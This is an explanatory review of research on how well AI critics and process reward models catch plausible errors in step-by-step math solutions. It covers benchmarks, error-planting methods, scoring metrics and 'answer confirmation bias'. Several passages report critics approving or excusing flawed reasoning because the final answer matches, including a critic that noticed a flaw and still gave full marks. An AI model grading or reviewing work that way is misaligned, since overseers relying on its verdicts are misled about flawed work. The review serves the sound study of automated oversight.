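# How well reasoning models catch plausible, fluent errors in step-by-step solutions

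## What a critic is asked to do and how its mistakes are counted

A critic is a language model that reads a finished piece of work, most often a worked solution to a math problem, and reports whether it contains an error. Many papers call it a "judge" or a "verifier". The strongest critics are usually reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers use critics to grade other models during training and to review code before deployment. In both jobs, the troublesome errors are plausible, fluent steps that are wrong, in otherwise sound solutions. To measure how many of these errors a critic catches, researchers either alter one step of a correct solution or reword a wrong step to make it persuasive.

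Process reward models, which are related to critics, are trained to score every step of a solution, usually without writing a critique. Developers use the scores to train other models or to choose among candidate solutions. The two categories overlap. ThinkPRM is a process reward model that writes out its verification step by step, and *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with ordinary process reward models.

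### The ProcessBench task

Much of this research uses a format from *PROCESSBENCH* (2024), by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues. The critic reads a problem and a solution divided into steps, numbered from 0. It returns the index of the earliest wrong step, or -1 if every step is right. The prompt, which *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reprints, instructs the model to review the solution paragraph by paragraph and put its answer in a box. The critic's explanation is not scored, so a critic that picks the right step for a bad reason gets full credit.

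Researchers can test a process reward model the same way by treating the first step that scores below a threshold as the error it has found. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.5 and counts a solution as correct if no step scores below it. A higher threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct steps. Critics that write prose have the same trade-off, but no explicit threshold to adjust.

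The task stops at the first error because the status of later steps is debatable once a solution has gone wrong. If step 3 gives x = 2 where x should be 3, step 4 may apply correct algebra to the wrong number, and Zheng and colleagues saw no clear way to label such a step. They defined errors fairly broadly. Their annotators looked for miscalculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications that a solution needs to be valid.

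The benchmark has 3,400 solutions, which twelve open models wrote to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. Its errors are natural ones that the models made while trying to solve the problems. The best critic of late 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini, averaged 87.9 on the benchmark. People with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled the solutions and found it hard even with reference solutions beside them. On the flawed solutions from the hardest subset, the first three annotators all agreed on the error's location less than half the time. When the first three disagreed, Zheng and colleagues brought in up to two more annotators, and they discarded the solution if no three agreed, which removed about 30% of the material. This made the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably also skewed the test towards errors that experts can agree on.

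### One solution in three versions

For example, a shop raises the price of an 80-dollar coat by 25%, then takes 25% off the raised price. What does the coat cost now?

| Step | Correct | Ordinary slip | Persuasive slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The increase is 25% of 80, which is 20, so the raised price is 100. | The increase is 25% of 80, which is 20, so the raised price is 100. | The increase is 25% of 80, which is 20, so the raised price is 100. |
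| 1 | The discount is 25% of 100, which is 25. | The discount is 25% of 80, which is 20. | The discount exactly mirrors the increase: both are 25% of the price of the coat, so the discount is clearly 20 as well. |
| 2 | The coat now costs 100 - 25 = 75. | The coat now costs 100 - 20 = 80. | The coat now costs 100 - 20 = 80. |

A critic should return -1 for the correct version and 1 for each of the others. The subtraction in step 2 is correct in all three columns, though the flawed versions subtract the wrong discount. Both flawed versions contain a planted error, one inserted on purpose, so its location is known without an annotator. Both take a percentage of the wrong price, and the persuasive version adds only a plausible reason and the word "clearly". A critic that recomputes each step should treat the two alike, and any difference in how often it catches them is due to wording.

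That gap matters for oversight because people rely on critics where they cannot check the work themselves. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) write that AI systems produce more code than people can review thoroughly, and they warn that teams may start to treat a clean automated review as a guarantee. People also often miss well-phrased errors, so they most need a critic to catch those. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one chain of reasoning each and asked whether it contained an error. Readers flagged 39.4% of the chains with a missing premise, against 15.5% of the sound ones, and confident wording cut flagging overall from 47.0% to 40.5%. Those chains concerned moral scenarios, not mathematics, but programmers had similar trouble with code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake,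 Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers supervise a coding agent, and the programmers fixed 28 of 71 defects that the automatic checks had let through. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, the programmer's confidence was 4 or 5 out of 5.

### Detection, false alarms and localization

Suppose a test set holds 100 flawed solutions and 100 correct ones. A critic flags 80 of the flawed solutions and names the step with the error in 60 of those 80. It also flags 20 of the correct solutions. The table compares this critic on the standard measures with a useless one that always answers "step 0", assuming that 10 of the flawed solutions go wrong at step 0.

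| Measure | Formula | Working critic | Always answers 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | flawed solutions flagged ÷ all flawed solutions | 80% | 100% |
| False alarm rate | correct solutions flagged ÷ all correct solutions | 20% | 100% |
| Exact localization | flawed solutions whose first wrong step the critic names ÷ all flawed solutions | 60% | 10% |
| Net discrimination | detection rate - false alarm rate | 60 points | 0 points |
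| ProcessBench F1 | 2 × L × P ÷ (L + P), where L is exact localization and P is 1 - false alarm rate | 68.6% | 0% |

Anyone who read only the first row would choose the useless critic. Net discrimination avoids this mistake because a critic that flags everything and a critic that flags nothing both score zero. It is also called Youden's J. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing between AI judges by an equivalent measure, balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1) ÷ 2.

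Real models produce the same reversal. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tested open models on ProcessBench solutions with the models' chain of thought switched off. Ministral-3-14B detected 96.9% of the flawed solutions, and Qwen3.6-27B detected 90.8%. But Ministral also flagged 69.1% of the correct solutions, against 18.5% for Qwen, so Qwen's net discrimination was much higher, at about 72 points to Ministral's 28. One author checked 50 of Ministral's false alarms by hand, judged 41 simply wrong, and suspected a mistake in the labels in only one case. Switching the chain of thought back on lowered Qwen's false alarm rate to 6.3%, though the runs with reasoning used about eighteen times as much output.

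A critic's false alarms can also rise while its detection rate barely changes, so the detection rate alone can miss the problem. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, separates sensitivity (how well someone tells flawed work from sound) from the criterion (how much evidence of a problem they need before they object). *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied it to five models checking restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Pooled detection never fell below 99.3%, while one model's false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the recommendations came with longer accounts of how carefully someone had checked them.

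The ProcessBench F1 is stricter than net discrimination because it gives no credit for flagging a flawed solution at the wrong step. *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) states that a flawed solution counts as caught only when the first flagged step is the annotated one. The F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of errors located and the share of correct solutions passed, so it is closer to the lower of the two. On grade-school problems, Zheng and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B located 44.4% of the errors but passed only 6.2% of the correct solutions, for an F1 of 10.9. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed every correct solution but located 7.7% of the errors, for an F1 of 14.3, where a plain average would have been 54.

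Localization should have its own row because it is harder than judging single steps. To name the first wrong step, a critic has to accept every earlier step and then reject that one. If it judged each step correctly 94% of the time, independently, it would correctly locate an error in the third step only about 83% of the time. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a gap of roughly that size on synthetic reasoning chains of seven to ten steps, where Gemini-3.1 scored 0.941 on judging steps and 0.825 on finding the first wrong one.

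A critic can name the faulty step without being able to say what is wrong with it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, scored detecting a flawed solution and identifying its error separately on graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but clearly worse at identifying the error. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) have judges check whether an answer cites a document that a newer one has replaced, and they count a catch only if the judge gives replacement as the reason. They also pair each faulty answer with a copy that differs only in having an earlier date, when the citation was still good. In their pilot, one open model flagged nearly every old citation whatever the date, so it would have scored very well on detection rate alone. The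 correct version of the coat problem is the same kind of control for the two slips.

### How many flags are right

The measures so far treat flawed and correct work separately. A person using a critic sees only the flags and wants to know how many to believe. That share, the precision, depends on how common errors are. With p for the share of steps that are wrong, D for the detection rate and A for the false alarm rate:

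precision = p × D ÷ (p × D + (1 - p) × A)

Suppose 5% of steps are wrong, and a critic flags 90% of the wrong steps and 10% of the correct ones (its false alarm rate). Out of 1,000 steps, it flags 45 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 correct ones. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is therefore 45 out of 140, or about 32%. Catching all 50 errors would raise precision only to 34%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 4.7% would raise it to 50%.

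Benchmarks tend to hide this problem because so many of their solutions contain errors. In ProcessBench, 2,221 of the 3,400 solutions are flawed, and a critic with the same two rates, counted per solution, would be right in 94% of its flags. The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per step or per solution. A critic that wrongly flags 10% of sound steps, independently of one another, will raise at least one false alarm on 57% of correct eight-step solutions. Per-step and per-solution figures from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

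Not all scores called F1 should be compared with each other. The ordinary F1 score combines precision with the detection rate, so it shifts with the share of errors in the test set. In an example from Collot and colleagues, 8.3% of the samples contained violations. One judge detected 76% of them with 15% false alarms, and the other detected 57% with 8%. The first judge had the better net discrimination (detection rate minus false alarm rate), by 61 points to 49, but its precision was only 0.32, and the second had the higher ordinary F1. The ProcessBench score doesn't depend on the share of errors, because each of its two parts is computed from only one kind of solution, flawed or correct. The "Balanced F1" in *Reasoning Jury* (2026) doesn't depend on it either, but it averages over individual steps and doesn't require finding the first error, so it isn't comparable with the ProcessBench score.

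Net discrimination treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, though few users would. Trębacz and colleagues value a code reviewer's comment as the chance that it is right times the benefit of a correct comment, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. At 32% precision, even if checking took no effort, the benefit of a correct comment would have to be more than twice the harm of a false alarm for commenting to be worthwhile. They accepted somewhat lower detection in the reviewer that OpenAI deployed because, they argue, developers bypass a noisy tool. For the automated checks that grade code during training, they prioritize catching mistakes and tolerate the false alarms.

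## Replacing one step of a sound solution with a plausible wrong one

To measure detection and false alarms fairly, researchers need pairs of solutions that differ only in the error. They usually make them by taking a correct solution and spoiling one step. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, give one of the clearest versions of the procedure:

1. **Choose a sound solution.** They started from PRM800K, a public collection of model-written solutions to competition problems in which people rated every step. They kept solutions of at least five steps in which every step had the top rating, meaning that it is correct and moves the solution forward. That left 450 solutions, or chains, with a median length of 13 steps.
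2. **Pick a step in the middle.** The step is a random one between 30% and 90% of the way through, so a critic can't succeed by inspecting only the first or last step.
3. **Have a language model rewrite it.** The model sees what came before and writes a version that sounds natural but doesn't follow. The prompt suggests flipping a comparison or an operation, swapping quantities, adding an unwarranted assumption or applying the wrong rule.
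4. **Leave every other step alone.**
5. **Check that the new step is wrong.** Practice varies most here. Some researchers use human checkers, some use panels of models, and Mittal and Arike rely on indirect evidence.

In the coat problem, the procedure might change the middle step to "the discount is 25% of 80, which is 20". The last step would still subtract 25 and reach the correct price of 75, so a critic that checked only the final answer would pass the solution.

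### Single steps and whole chains

Mittal and Arike tested three critics from 2025: GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and the small OpenAI reasoning model o4-mini. In the first task, the critic read a solution up to the rewritten step and judged whether that step followed. In the second, it read the whole chain and named the first step that didn't follow, or answered -1 if there was none. The critics also did both tasks on the untouched solutions, to measure false alarm rates.

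| Task | Critic | Detection | False alarms | Net discrimination | Exact step named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 81.6 points | – |
| Single step | GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 71.3 points | – |
| Single step | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 65.1 points | – |
| Whole chain | o4-mini | 94.2% | 40.4% | 53.8 points | 68.0% |
| Whole chain | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 49.3% | 39.1 points | 55.8% |
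| Whole chain | GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 54.9% | 34.4 points | 57.6% |

On single steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most errors but had the worst net discrimination, because it also flagged almost three in ten correct steps. The reasoning model came first on both tasks, but it was the only one in the comparison, so its lead could be due to something other than its long chain of thought.

The false alarm rates on whole chains are high, even though people had approved every step, partly because the chains are long. If o4-mini had wrongly flagged 10.4% of steps independently, it would have flagged about 76% of 13-step chains. It flagged 40.4%, so it was less likely to flag each step when it saw the whole solution.

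The prompts probably also inflated the false alarms. They gave the critic the steps but not the problem, and the single-step prompt required each step to be derivable from the earlier ones alone. A step that takes the coat's price of 80 dollars from the problem would fail that test. Critics that are given the problem raise far fewer false alarms. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) collects ProcessBench results in which the older reasoning model o1-mini flagged only 4.9% of the correct solutions to problems from the same competition dataset. The 40.4% is therefore a poor guide to how o4-mini would behave in ordinary use.

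False alarms may also explain why critics detect errors so much more often than they locate them. o4-mini flagged 94.2% of the spoiled chains but named the right step in only 68.0%, a gap of 26 points. The gap was 32 points for GPT-4.1 and 33 for DeepSeek-V3.1. Mittal and Arike suggest that critics stop at the first suspicious step and never reach the planted one, and a rough calculation supports this explanation for o4-mini. The planted step is on average 56% of the way through its chain. If o4-mini's false alarms were spread evenly along the chains, about 25% of chains would have one before the planted step, which would account for nearly the whole gap. The steps o4-mini named also tended to be too early, by 1.2 steps on average, while the average distance in either direction was 1.5 steps. DeepSeek-V3.1's errors were more evenly split between early and late, so early false alarms explain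 less of its gap.

Newer models also flag errors too early. On the science and logic problems of *LSR-Ben* (2026), GPT-5.5 flagged a step before the labelled first error in 34% to 48% of flawed solutions, depending on the type of error. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem with GPRM, a process reward model that sees the later steps before it judges the current one. Reading ahead cut the share of first errors it placed wrongly from 37.6% to 15.7%. They attribute most of the gain to detours that look like mistakes until a later step uses them.

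*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find the first error in a student's work even when given a correct solution. They did markedly better when given a corrected version of the student's own solution, whose steps line up with the original. This suggests that part of the difficulty is matching the steps of two different solutions.

### Which rewrites slip through

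o4-mini missed 36 of the 450 rewritten steps in the single-step task. Mittal and Arike sorted all the rewrites by how much of the original text survived:

| Type of edit | Number | o4-mini's detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only numbers changed | 130 | 93.1% |
| An operation or comparison changed | 117 | 94.9% |
| Minor rewrite | 161 | 91.3% |
| Moderate rewrite | 37 | 81.1% |
| Major rewrite | 5 | 100% |

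The paper concludes that moderate rewrites are the hardest to catch, because they change enough wording to prevent a simple comparison with the earlier steps but still read as plausible mathematics. That may be right, but the result rests on seven missed errors out of 37, so the true detection rate for such rewrites could easily be 90%.

The difference between symbols and words is supported by more data. Mathematical symbols were much denser in the rewrites that o4-mini caught than in those it missed (0.235 against 0.139), though caught and missed rewrites were almost the same length. Phrases such as "let", "substitute" and "just need" were more common in the missed steps, while fractions, roots and sums were more common in the caught ones. A critic can recompute a fraction, but it has to judge whether a plan for what to do next makes sense. When o4-mini was right, its explanation tended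 to say that a step "does not follow". When it was wrong, it often called the step "a valid next step" without showing any check.

All three critics caught 79.8% of the rewrites, and few went undetected by all three. Mittal and Arike estimate that combining critics could raise detection above 98%. But if a flag from any one critic were enough to reject a solution, the false alarm rate would be at least 29.6%, the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 alone.

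Solution length made little difference to o4-mini here, but it seems to matter a lot in longer arguments. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) describes a test in which a model altered one line in each of a set of real mathematical proofs, for example by changing a closed interval to an open one. Detection fell steeply as the proofs got longer.

### Missing, redundant and reordered steps

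A rewritten step is at least there to be examined. Critics do worse when the flaw is an omission.

Mittal and Arike also deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and had the critics rate each solution's completeness from 0 to 4. This time the critics could see the problem. GPT-4.1 gave reference ratings after seeing the original solution and a list of the deleted steps. With 70% of the middle steps deleted, the reference ratings averaged 2.17 and o4-mini's averaged 2.91. More than half of o4-mini's ratings were 3 or 4, the scores for solutions with most or all of the reasoning present. Its ratings correlated only weakly with the reference ratings, at 0.33 for the heaviest deletions and 0.15 for the lightest. DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings did not correlate with the reference ratings when 10% of the steps were deleted.

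The reference is weak because GPT-4.1 was also one of the critics and no person rated the solutions. Deleting one easy step from a long solution may also do no harm. But if a critic gives a solution nearly 3 out of 4 when most of its middle is missing, it is probably responding to how smoothly the rest reads.

An older benchmark, *PRMBENCH* (2025), shows a similar weakness. Song, Su and colleagues had GPT-4o plant eight kinds of flaw in correct PRM800K solutions, then tested two reasoning models, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on a sample of roughly 48 solutions for each kind. The rates in the table are calculated over individual steps.

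| Planted flaw | o1-mini: detection | o1-mini: net | DeepSeek-R1: detection | DeepSeek-R1: net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 33.1% | 21.7 | 43.7% | 26.3 |
| Circular reasoning | 46.6% | 27.2 | 57.3% | 28.9 |
| Redundant step | 41.5% | 31.9 | 53.3% | 35.5 |
| Subtly altered statement | 48.2% | 32.7 | 54.1% | 41.4 |
| Contradiction between steps | 68.6% | 53.0 | 65.7% | 51.7 |
| False statement | 69.8% | 55.4 | 69.0% | 47.0 |
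| False statement in a confident tone | 72.7% | 60.0 | 78.1% | 66.9 |
| Rule that doesn't apply here | 77.8% | 65.5 | 84.1% | 69.8 |

Both models were worst at noticing a missing condition, such as when a solution divides by a quantity without ruling out that it is zero. Critics have improved since then, but the order of difficulty has changed little. The larger GPRM model scores 74.6 on the benchmark's combined measure, compared with 68.8 for the best model in the original paper. Its lowest scores are still for circular reasoning (64.8), missing conditions (65.9) and redundant steps (69.5), and it scores between 75 and 83 on the other five types.

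In *MAMath-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 203 flawed chains, 83 with wrong steps and 30 each with redundant, repeated, missing and swapped steps. Several systems caught nearly all the wrong and repeated steps. No system caught more than about a third of the redundant ones, and many caught only about 10%. Results for missing steps were moderate. Most systems scored close to zero on swapped steps, where two steps that depend on each other trade places, and Qwen3-VL-32B did best. Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by how much of the chain a critic has to check. It can spot a wrong sum within one step, but to notice a swap it has to track which steps depend on which.

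The scoring probably exaggerates the weakness. A critic must name both the right location and the right category to score a hit, and some flaws fit more than one category. If two steps are swapped, for example, the first uses a result that the solution hasn't derived yet, which also looks like a missing step. A critic that flagged the right place but called it a missing step would get no credit. The paper reports no false alarm rates for this test, so the critics with near-perfect scores on wrong steps could also be flagging too many correct ones.

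Redundancy is arguably not an error. One solution in *PRMBENCH* converts lire to dollars correctly but is counted as flawed because it repeats two calculations to confirm them, which many teachers would praise. A critic looking for mathematical mistakes can reasonably accept that solution, so low scores on redundancy matter less than low scores on missing conditions.

### When a planted error makes a poor test

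If the later steps are left unchanged, they can reveal the error. In the spoiled coat solution, one step gives a discount of 20 dollars and the next subtracts 25, so a critic can notice the mismatch without understanding percentages. The single-step task in *C²-Faith* avoids this problem because the critic sees nothing after the rewritten step. The whole-chain task does show the later steps, but o4-mini's detection rate was only 2 points higher on it.

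Some researchers require such a clash. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) plants errors in research papers, and a verification stage then looks for related passages that contradict the altered one and discards edits that aren't really errors. A contradiction is good evidence that an error is real, but requiring one also favours errors that a reader could find just by comparing passages. The two flawed coat solutions shown earlier avoid the clash by carrying the wrong discount through to a final price of 80 dollars. But a critic that solves the problem itself can then tell from the answer alone that something is wrong.

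Wording can also reveal an error. In an example from Song and colleagues, the planted passage introduces the formula for a sum of two sines where the problem needs a product. The solution then recovers and ends with the remark that "the mistake didn't change the value of x". The labels are also questionable. All six steps of the planted passage are labeled wrong, but the formula stated in one of them is a correct identity that doesn't help with this problem. Gemini 2.0's reasoning version accepted that step, and the benchmark counted this as a missed error.

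Rewrites can also be valid by accident. One of Mittal and Arike's examples changes "5! = 120" to "4! = 24", which is true, so whether it is an error depends on what the solution needed. The risk is greater when the rewriting model is given little context, and the prompt for the proof test in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* includes only the line to be changed.

Checks in two papers give a rough idea of how often a rewritten step is still sound. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the *PRMBENCH* solutions and approved just over 92% of the modifications. For *FaithformBench* (2026), a panel of three models checked 12,784 single-step rewrites and judged 97.8% of them effective. If 2.2% of the rewrites in *C²-Faith* were also sound, about 10 of o4-mini's 36 misses could be correct judgments, and if 8% were sound, all 36 could be. Sound rewrites would also weaken the finding about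 words and symbols, because a vague sentence is more likely than an equation to still be defensible after a rewrite.

Using models to remove bad rewrites makes the remaining test easier, because it also discards some of the errors that models find hardest to see. In the human check for *FaithformBench*, people and the panel disagreed nine times, and in seven of those cases the panel had rejected a rewrite that the human considered a real error.

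Finally, it can be unclear which step is the first wrong one. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, describe a solution that misidentifies a pattern of remainders in one step and applies it in the next. Either step could reasonably count as the error, so they accept any answer within one step of the human label. Planting an error at a chosen step reduces this ambiguity but doesn't remove it. If "4! = 24" replaces "5! = 120", a critic could fairly object to the next step, which still uses 120.

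The same tolerance would raise DeepSeek-V3.1's localization rate in *C²-Faith* from 56% to about 67%, but o4-mini's only from 68% to about 71%. When o4-mini named the wrong step, that step was usually well away from the planted error.

Tang and colleagues also made the scoring stricter by giving a critic credit only if it named the labelled step and its correction reached the right answer. They had seen critics name the step without understanding the mistake. In a problem about handshakes, one critic chose the right step but "corrected" the answer to 22, when it should have been 12. Under the stricter rule, o1-mini averaged 65 on ProcessBench, compared with 87.9 under the original rules. Most of the drop came from the two hardest sets of problems, where a critic may be able to see that a step is wrong without being able to solve the problem.

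## Flawed reasoning that ends in the correct answer

A critic that can solve a problem itself can approve a solution just because the final answers match, without reading the reasoning closely. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, call this "answer confirmation bias". The shortcut usually gives the right verdict, because most correct answers come from sound reasoning. It fails on answer-preserving flaws, where the reasoning is wrong but the final answer is still correct. In the coat solution, for example, the discount is wrong but the final price of 75 is correct, so a critic has to check the middle step to find the error.

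Critics that judge a solution by its final answer add little where developers most need them. A simple program can compare final answers, so the reason to add a critic is to catch flawed reasoning behind correct ones. This approach also fails on mathematical proofs, which have no final number to compare.

### The VAIR test

Sun and colleagues built a test set called VAIR, for "valid answer, invalid reasoning". They took correct solutions to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to competition mathematics and introduced flaws into the reasoning in four ways.

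| Flaw | How they made it | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Delete a fact from the problem, so that the solution relies on something the problem no longer states | 258 |
| Shuffled steps | Put the steps in random order | 259 |
| Missing step | Remove a step that the argument needs | 228 |
| Circular reasoning | Have Gemini 3 Flash assert the correct answer in confident academic prose, without deriving it | 256 |

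The study also used two control sets of 861 solutions each. One has the original problems with their sound solutions, to measure false alarms. For the other, Gemini 3 Flash wrote solutions with a plausible error and a wrong final answer, so a critic can catch them just by comparing answers.

The critics graded each solution from 0 to 3. Sun and colleagues counted a 3 as a pass and anything lower as a flag. The critics' prompt included six graded examples and an instruction to grade strictly on the reasoning. In the examples, a solution with its steps out of order scores 1, and a solution that makes up information missing from the problem scores 0.

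All nine reasoning models in the test did well on everything except VAIR. They solved at least 94.7% of the problems, passed at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and flagged at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. The table compares some of the models with people on the VAIR solutions.

| Grader | VAIR solutions flagged | Net discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% | 74 to 80 points |
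| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% | 69 to 76 points |
| People | 74.5% | 58 points |
| GPT 6 Astra | 54% to 79% | 44 to 69 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7% | 44 to 50 points |
| GPT 5 | 51.6% | 42 to 48 points |
| o1 | 25.2% | 16 to 22 points |

The models' false alarm rates ran from 3.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 9.5% for GPT 6 Astra, so most of the net figures are ranges. GPT 6 Astra's detection rate is between those of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models are clearly better than o1, but even Claude Fable 5 gave full marks to one flawed solution in six.

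The human participants were 195 US adults with at least a secondary education, who used the same rubric and examples. They solved 80.8% of their problems and flagged 80.3% of the solutions with wrong answers. Their detection rate was only about 6 points lower on VAIR than on solutions with wrong answers, while GPT 5's was at least 45 points lower. The comparison somewhat favors people because all their problems came from the grade-school set, where the models also did better. People also wrongly flagged 16.9% of the sound solutions, more than any model did, so some of their detections came from applying a stricter standard.

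More seriously, the two flawed sets differ in the kind of flaw as well as the final answer. The solutions with wrong answers contain ordinary mistakes, such as bad arithmetic or a misread problem. None of the VAIR flaws involves a false calculation, so a critic that recomputes every line finds nothing wrong. Critics also struggled with missing and swapped steps in the tests described earlier. The low scores could therefore be due to the kind of flaw, the correct answer, or both.

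Two simpler explanations look unlikely. The first is that critics recognized Gemini's writing style in the solutions with wrong answers. To test this, Sun and colleagues had Gemini write 240 new solutions that imitated the original ones, and five models still flagged between 88.8% and 99.6% of them. The second is that the models put less effort into grading than into solving. People did spend less time on grading, but the models wrote more when they graded VAIR solutions than when they solved problems.

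### Which flaws get through

The models caught most of the circular reasoning, but many struggled with shuffled steps, and all did poorly on missing steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 lead mainly because they caught more of the shuffled steps and missing premises. Sun and colleagues also tested open models, whose internals they wanted to study, and asked them only whether each solution was correct. The table shows how many of the flawed solutions three of these open models caught.

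| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 88.3% | 100% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 63.0% | 73.2% |
| Missing step | 41.1% | 13.7% | 37.5% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 17.2% | 50.0% |

Process reward models have a similar weakness, even though they are trained to score steps. Sun and colleagues tested three of them and Jev, a model that grades whole solutions. The four models flagged 69.5% to 93.8% of the solutions with wrong answers, but only 41.6% to 67.8% of the VAIR solutions. The best on VAIR, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, had a net discrimination of 47 points, about the same as GPT 5. It caught 91% of the circular solutions and 49% of those with a missing step.

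The way developers label training data may contribute. To label a step, they often have a model finish the solution from there many times and count how often it reaches the correct answer. A strong model can fix missing or confused reasoning and still reach the correct answer, so a bad step can be labeled as good. Sun and colleagues offer this explanation only as a conjecture.

Answer confirmation doesn't explain the missing premises very well, because the altered problem has no answer for the critic to work out. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, suggests another explanation: models check whether they have enough information to calculate with, and pay less attention to where that information came from. Madiraju added an unsupported premise to the question in each of a series of word problems and asked four open models for the answer. Some premises were useless,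 such as a character's birthplace in a question about money. Others were usable because they supplied a made-up price. Gemma-4-26B objected that the question was unanswerable in 90.7% of cases with a useless premise and 78.7% with a usable one. For the much smaller Gemma-4-E2B, the rate fell from 85.3% to 55.3%.

Madiraju acknowledges that it is reasonable to accept a premise from the person asking the question. But a critic with the same habit would also accept a number that a solution introduces without support. Another of Madiraju's experiments suggests that models fill in missing values more readily than they correct wrong ones. Gemma-4-E2B received chains of thought with a value deleted or corrupted. When the change came late in the chain, the model recovered the correct answer 97.9% of the time after a deletion but only 34.5% after a corruption.

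### Does the correct answer cause the approval?

Sun and colleagues looked for answer confirmation in three places: the critics' written reasoning, their internal activations, and the effect of changing the answer.

Claude Haiku 5.5 classified each critic's chain of thought, or a summary of it where the developer hides the full text. Haiku recorded whether the critic solved the problem independently or traced the solution's steps, and whether it missed the flaw, noticed but excused it, or rejected the solution. On VAIR solutions, critics often solved the problem first, and they often missed or excused the flaw. Excuses largely disappeared when the final answer was wrong.

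One problem involved a 60-mile bike trip with stops 20 miles from the start and 15 miles from the end. The solution subtracted 20 from 60 to get 40, then gave the correct distance between the stops, 25 miles. DeepSeek R1 identified that the solution never used the 15 miles, but concluded that the student had used the number "internally" and gave full marks.

This example fits the idea that critics excuse flaws when the answer is correct, but R1 was tracing the steps, so critics can also pass flawed reasoning without solving the problem first. The labels for whether a critic solved or traced are also rough. Sun and colleagues sorted 100 chains by hand and agreed with Haiku on 73% of them, while random labels in the same proportions would have agreed on about 51%. Haiku's instructions defined independent solving as solving the problem and then glossing over the student's steps, so the label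 partly includes the failure it is supposed to explain. In the hand-sorted sample, 38 critics solved the problem independently. The flaw got past 35 critics, of whom 23 missed it and 12 excused it.

The evidence from activations comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal state. Sun and colleagues trained probes to recognize sound reasoning, using sound solutions that the model had passed and flawed ones that it had rejected. On new solutions of these two kinds, the best probe for GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, was right about 89% of the time. On flawed solutions that the model had passed, the probe was right less than half the time. The researchers also applied probes at ten points in the model's chain of thought. For the flawed solutions that the model had passed, the probes' estimated probability that the reasoning was valid rose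 from near 50% at the start to above 80% just before the verdict.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the correct answer gradually overrides the model's internal representation of bad reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the probe learned only to predict the model's verdict. In the probe's training examples, the model had passed every sound solution and rejected every flawed one, so a probe that predicted the verdict would have scored just as well. It would also have classed the flawed solutions that fooled the model as valid, with growing confidence as the verdict approached.

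Probes trained on all the solutions, including those that fooled the model, give mixed results. For GPT-oss-20B, one such probe performed near chance on the solutions that fooled the model. But in a breakdown by type of flaw, these probes caught 84% of the shuffled solutions, while the model caught 23%. The probes beat all three models in the table above by at least 43 percentage points on shuffled steps and at least 16 on missing steps, but by no more than 5 on missing premises. Sun and colleagues infer that the models often detect shuffled or missing steps internally but pass the solution anyway, whereas they fail to detect missing premises at all. However, the probes may have detected only that the text was jumbled, not that the argument fails.

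In the most direct test, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that a model had judged correct and raised each whole-number answer by one. They either gave the model the altered text or used activation patching, in which the model reads the original text but the researchers replace its activations at the answer with those that the wrong answer produced. The table shows how often the verdict changed from correct to incorrect.

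| Model | Wrong answer in the text | Activations replaced at every layer | Activations replaced at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

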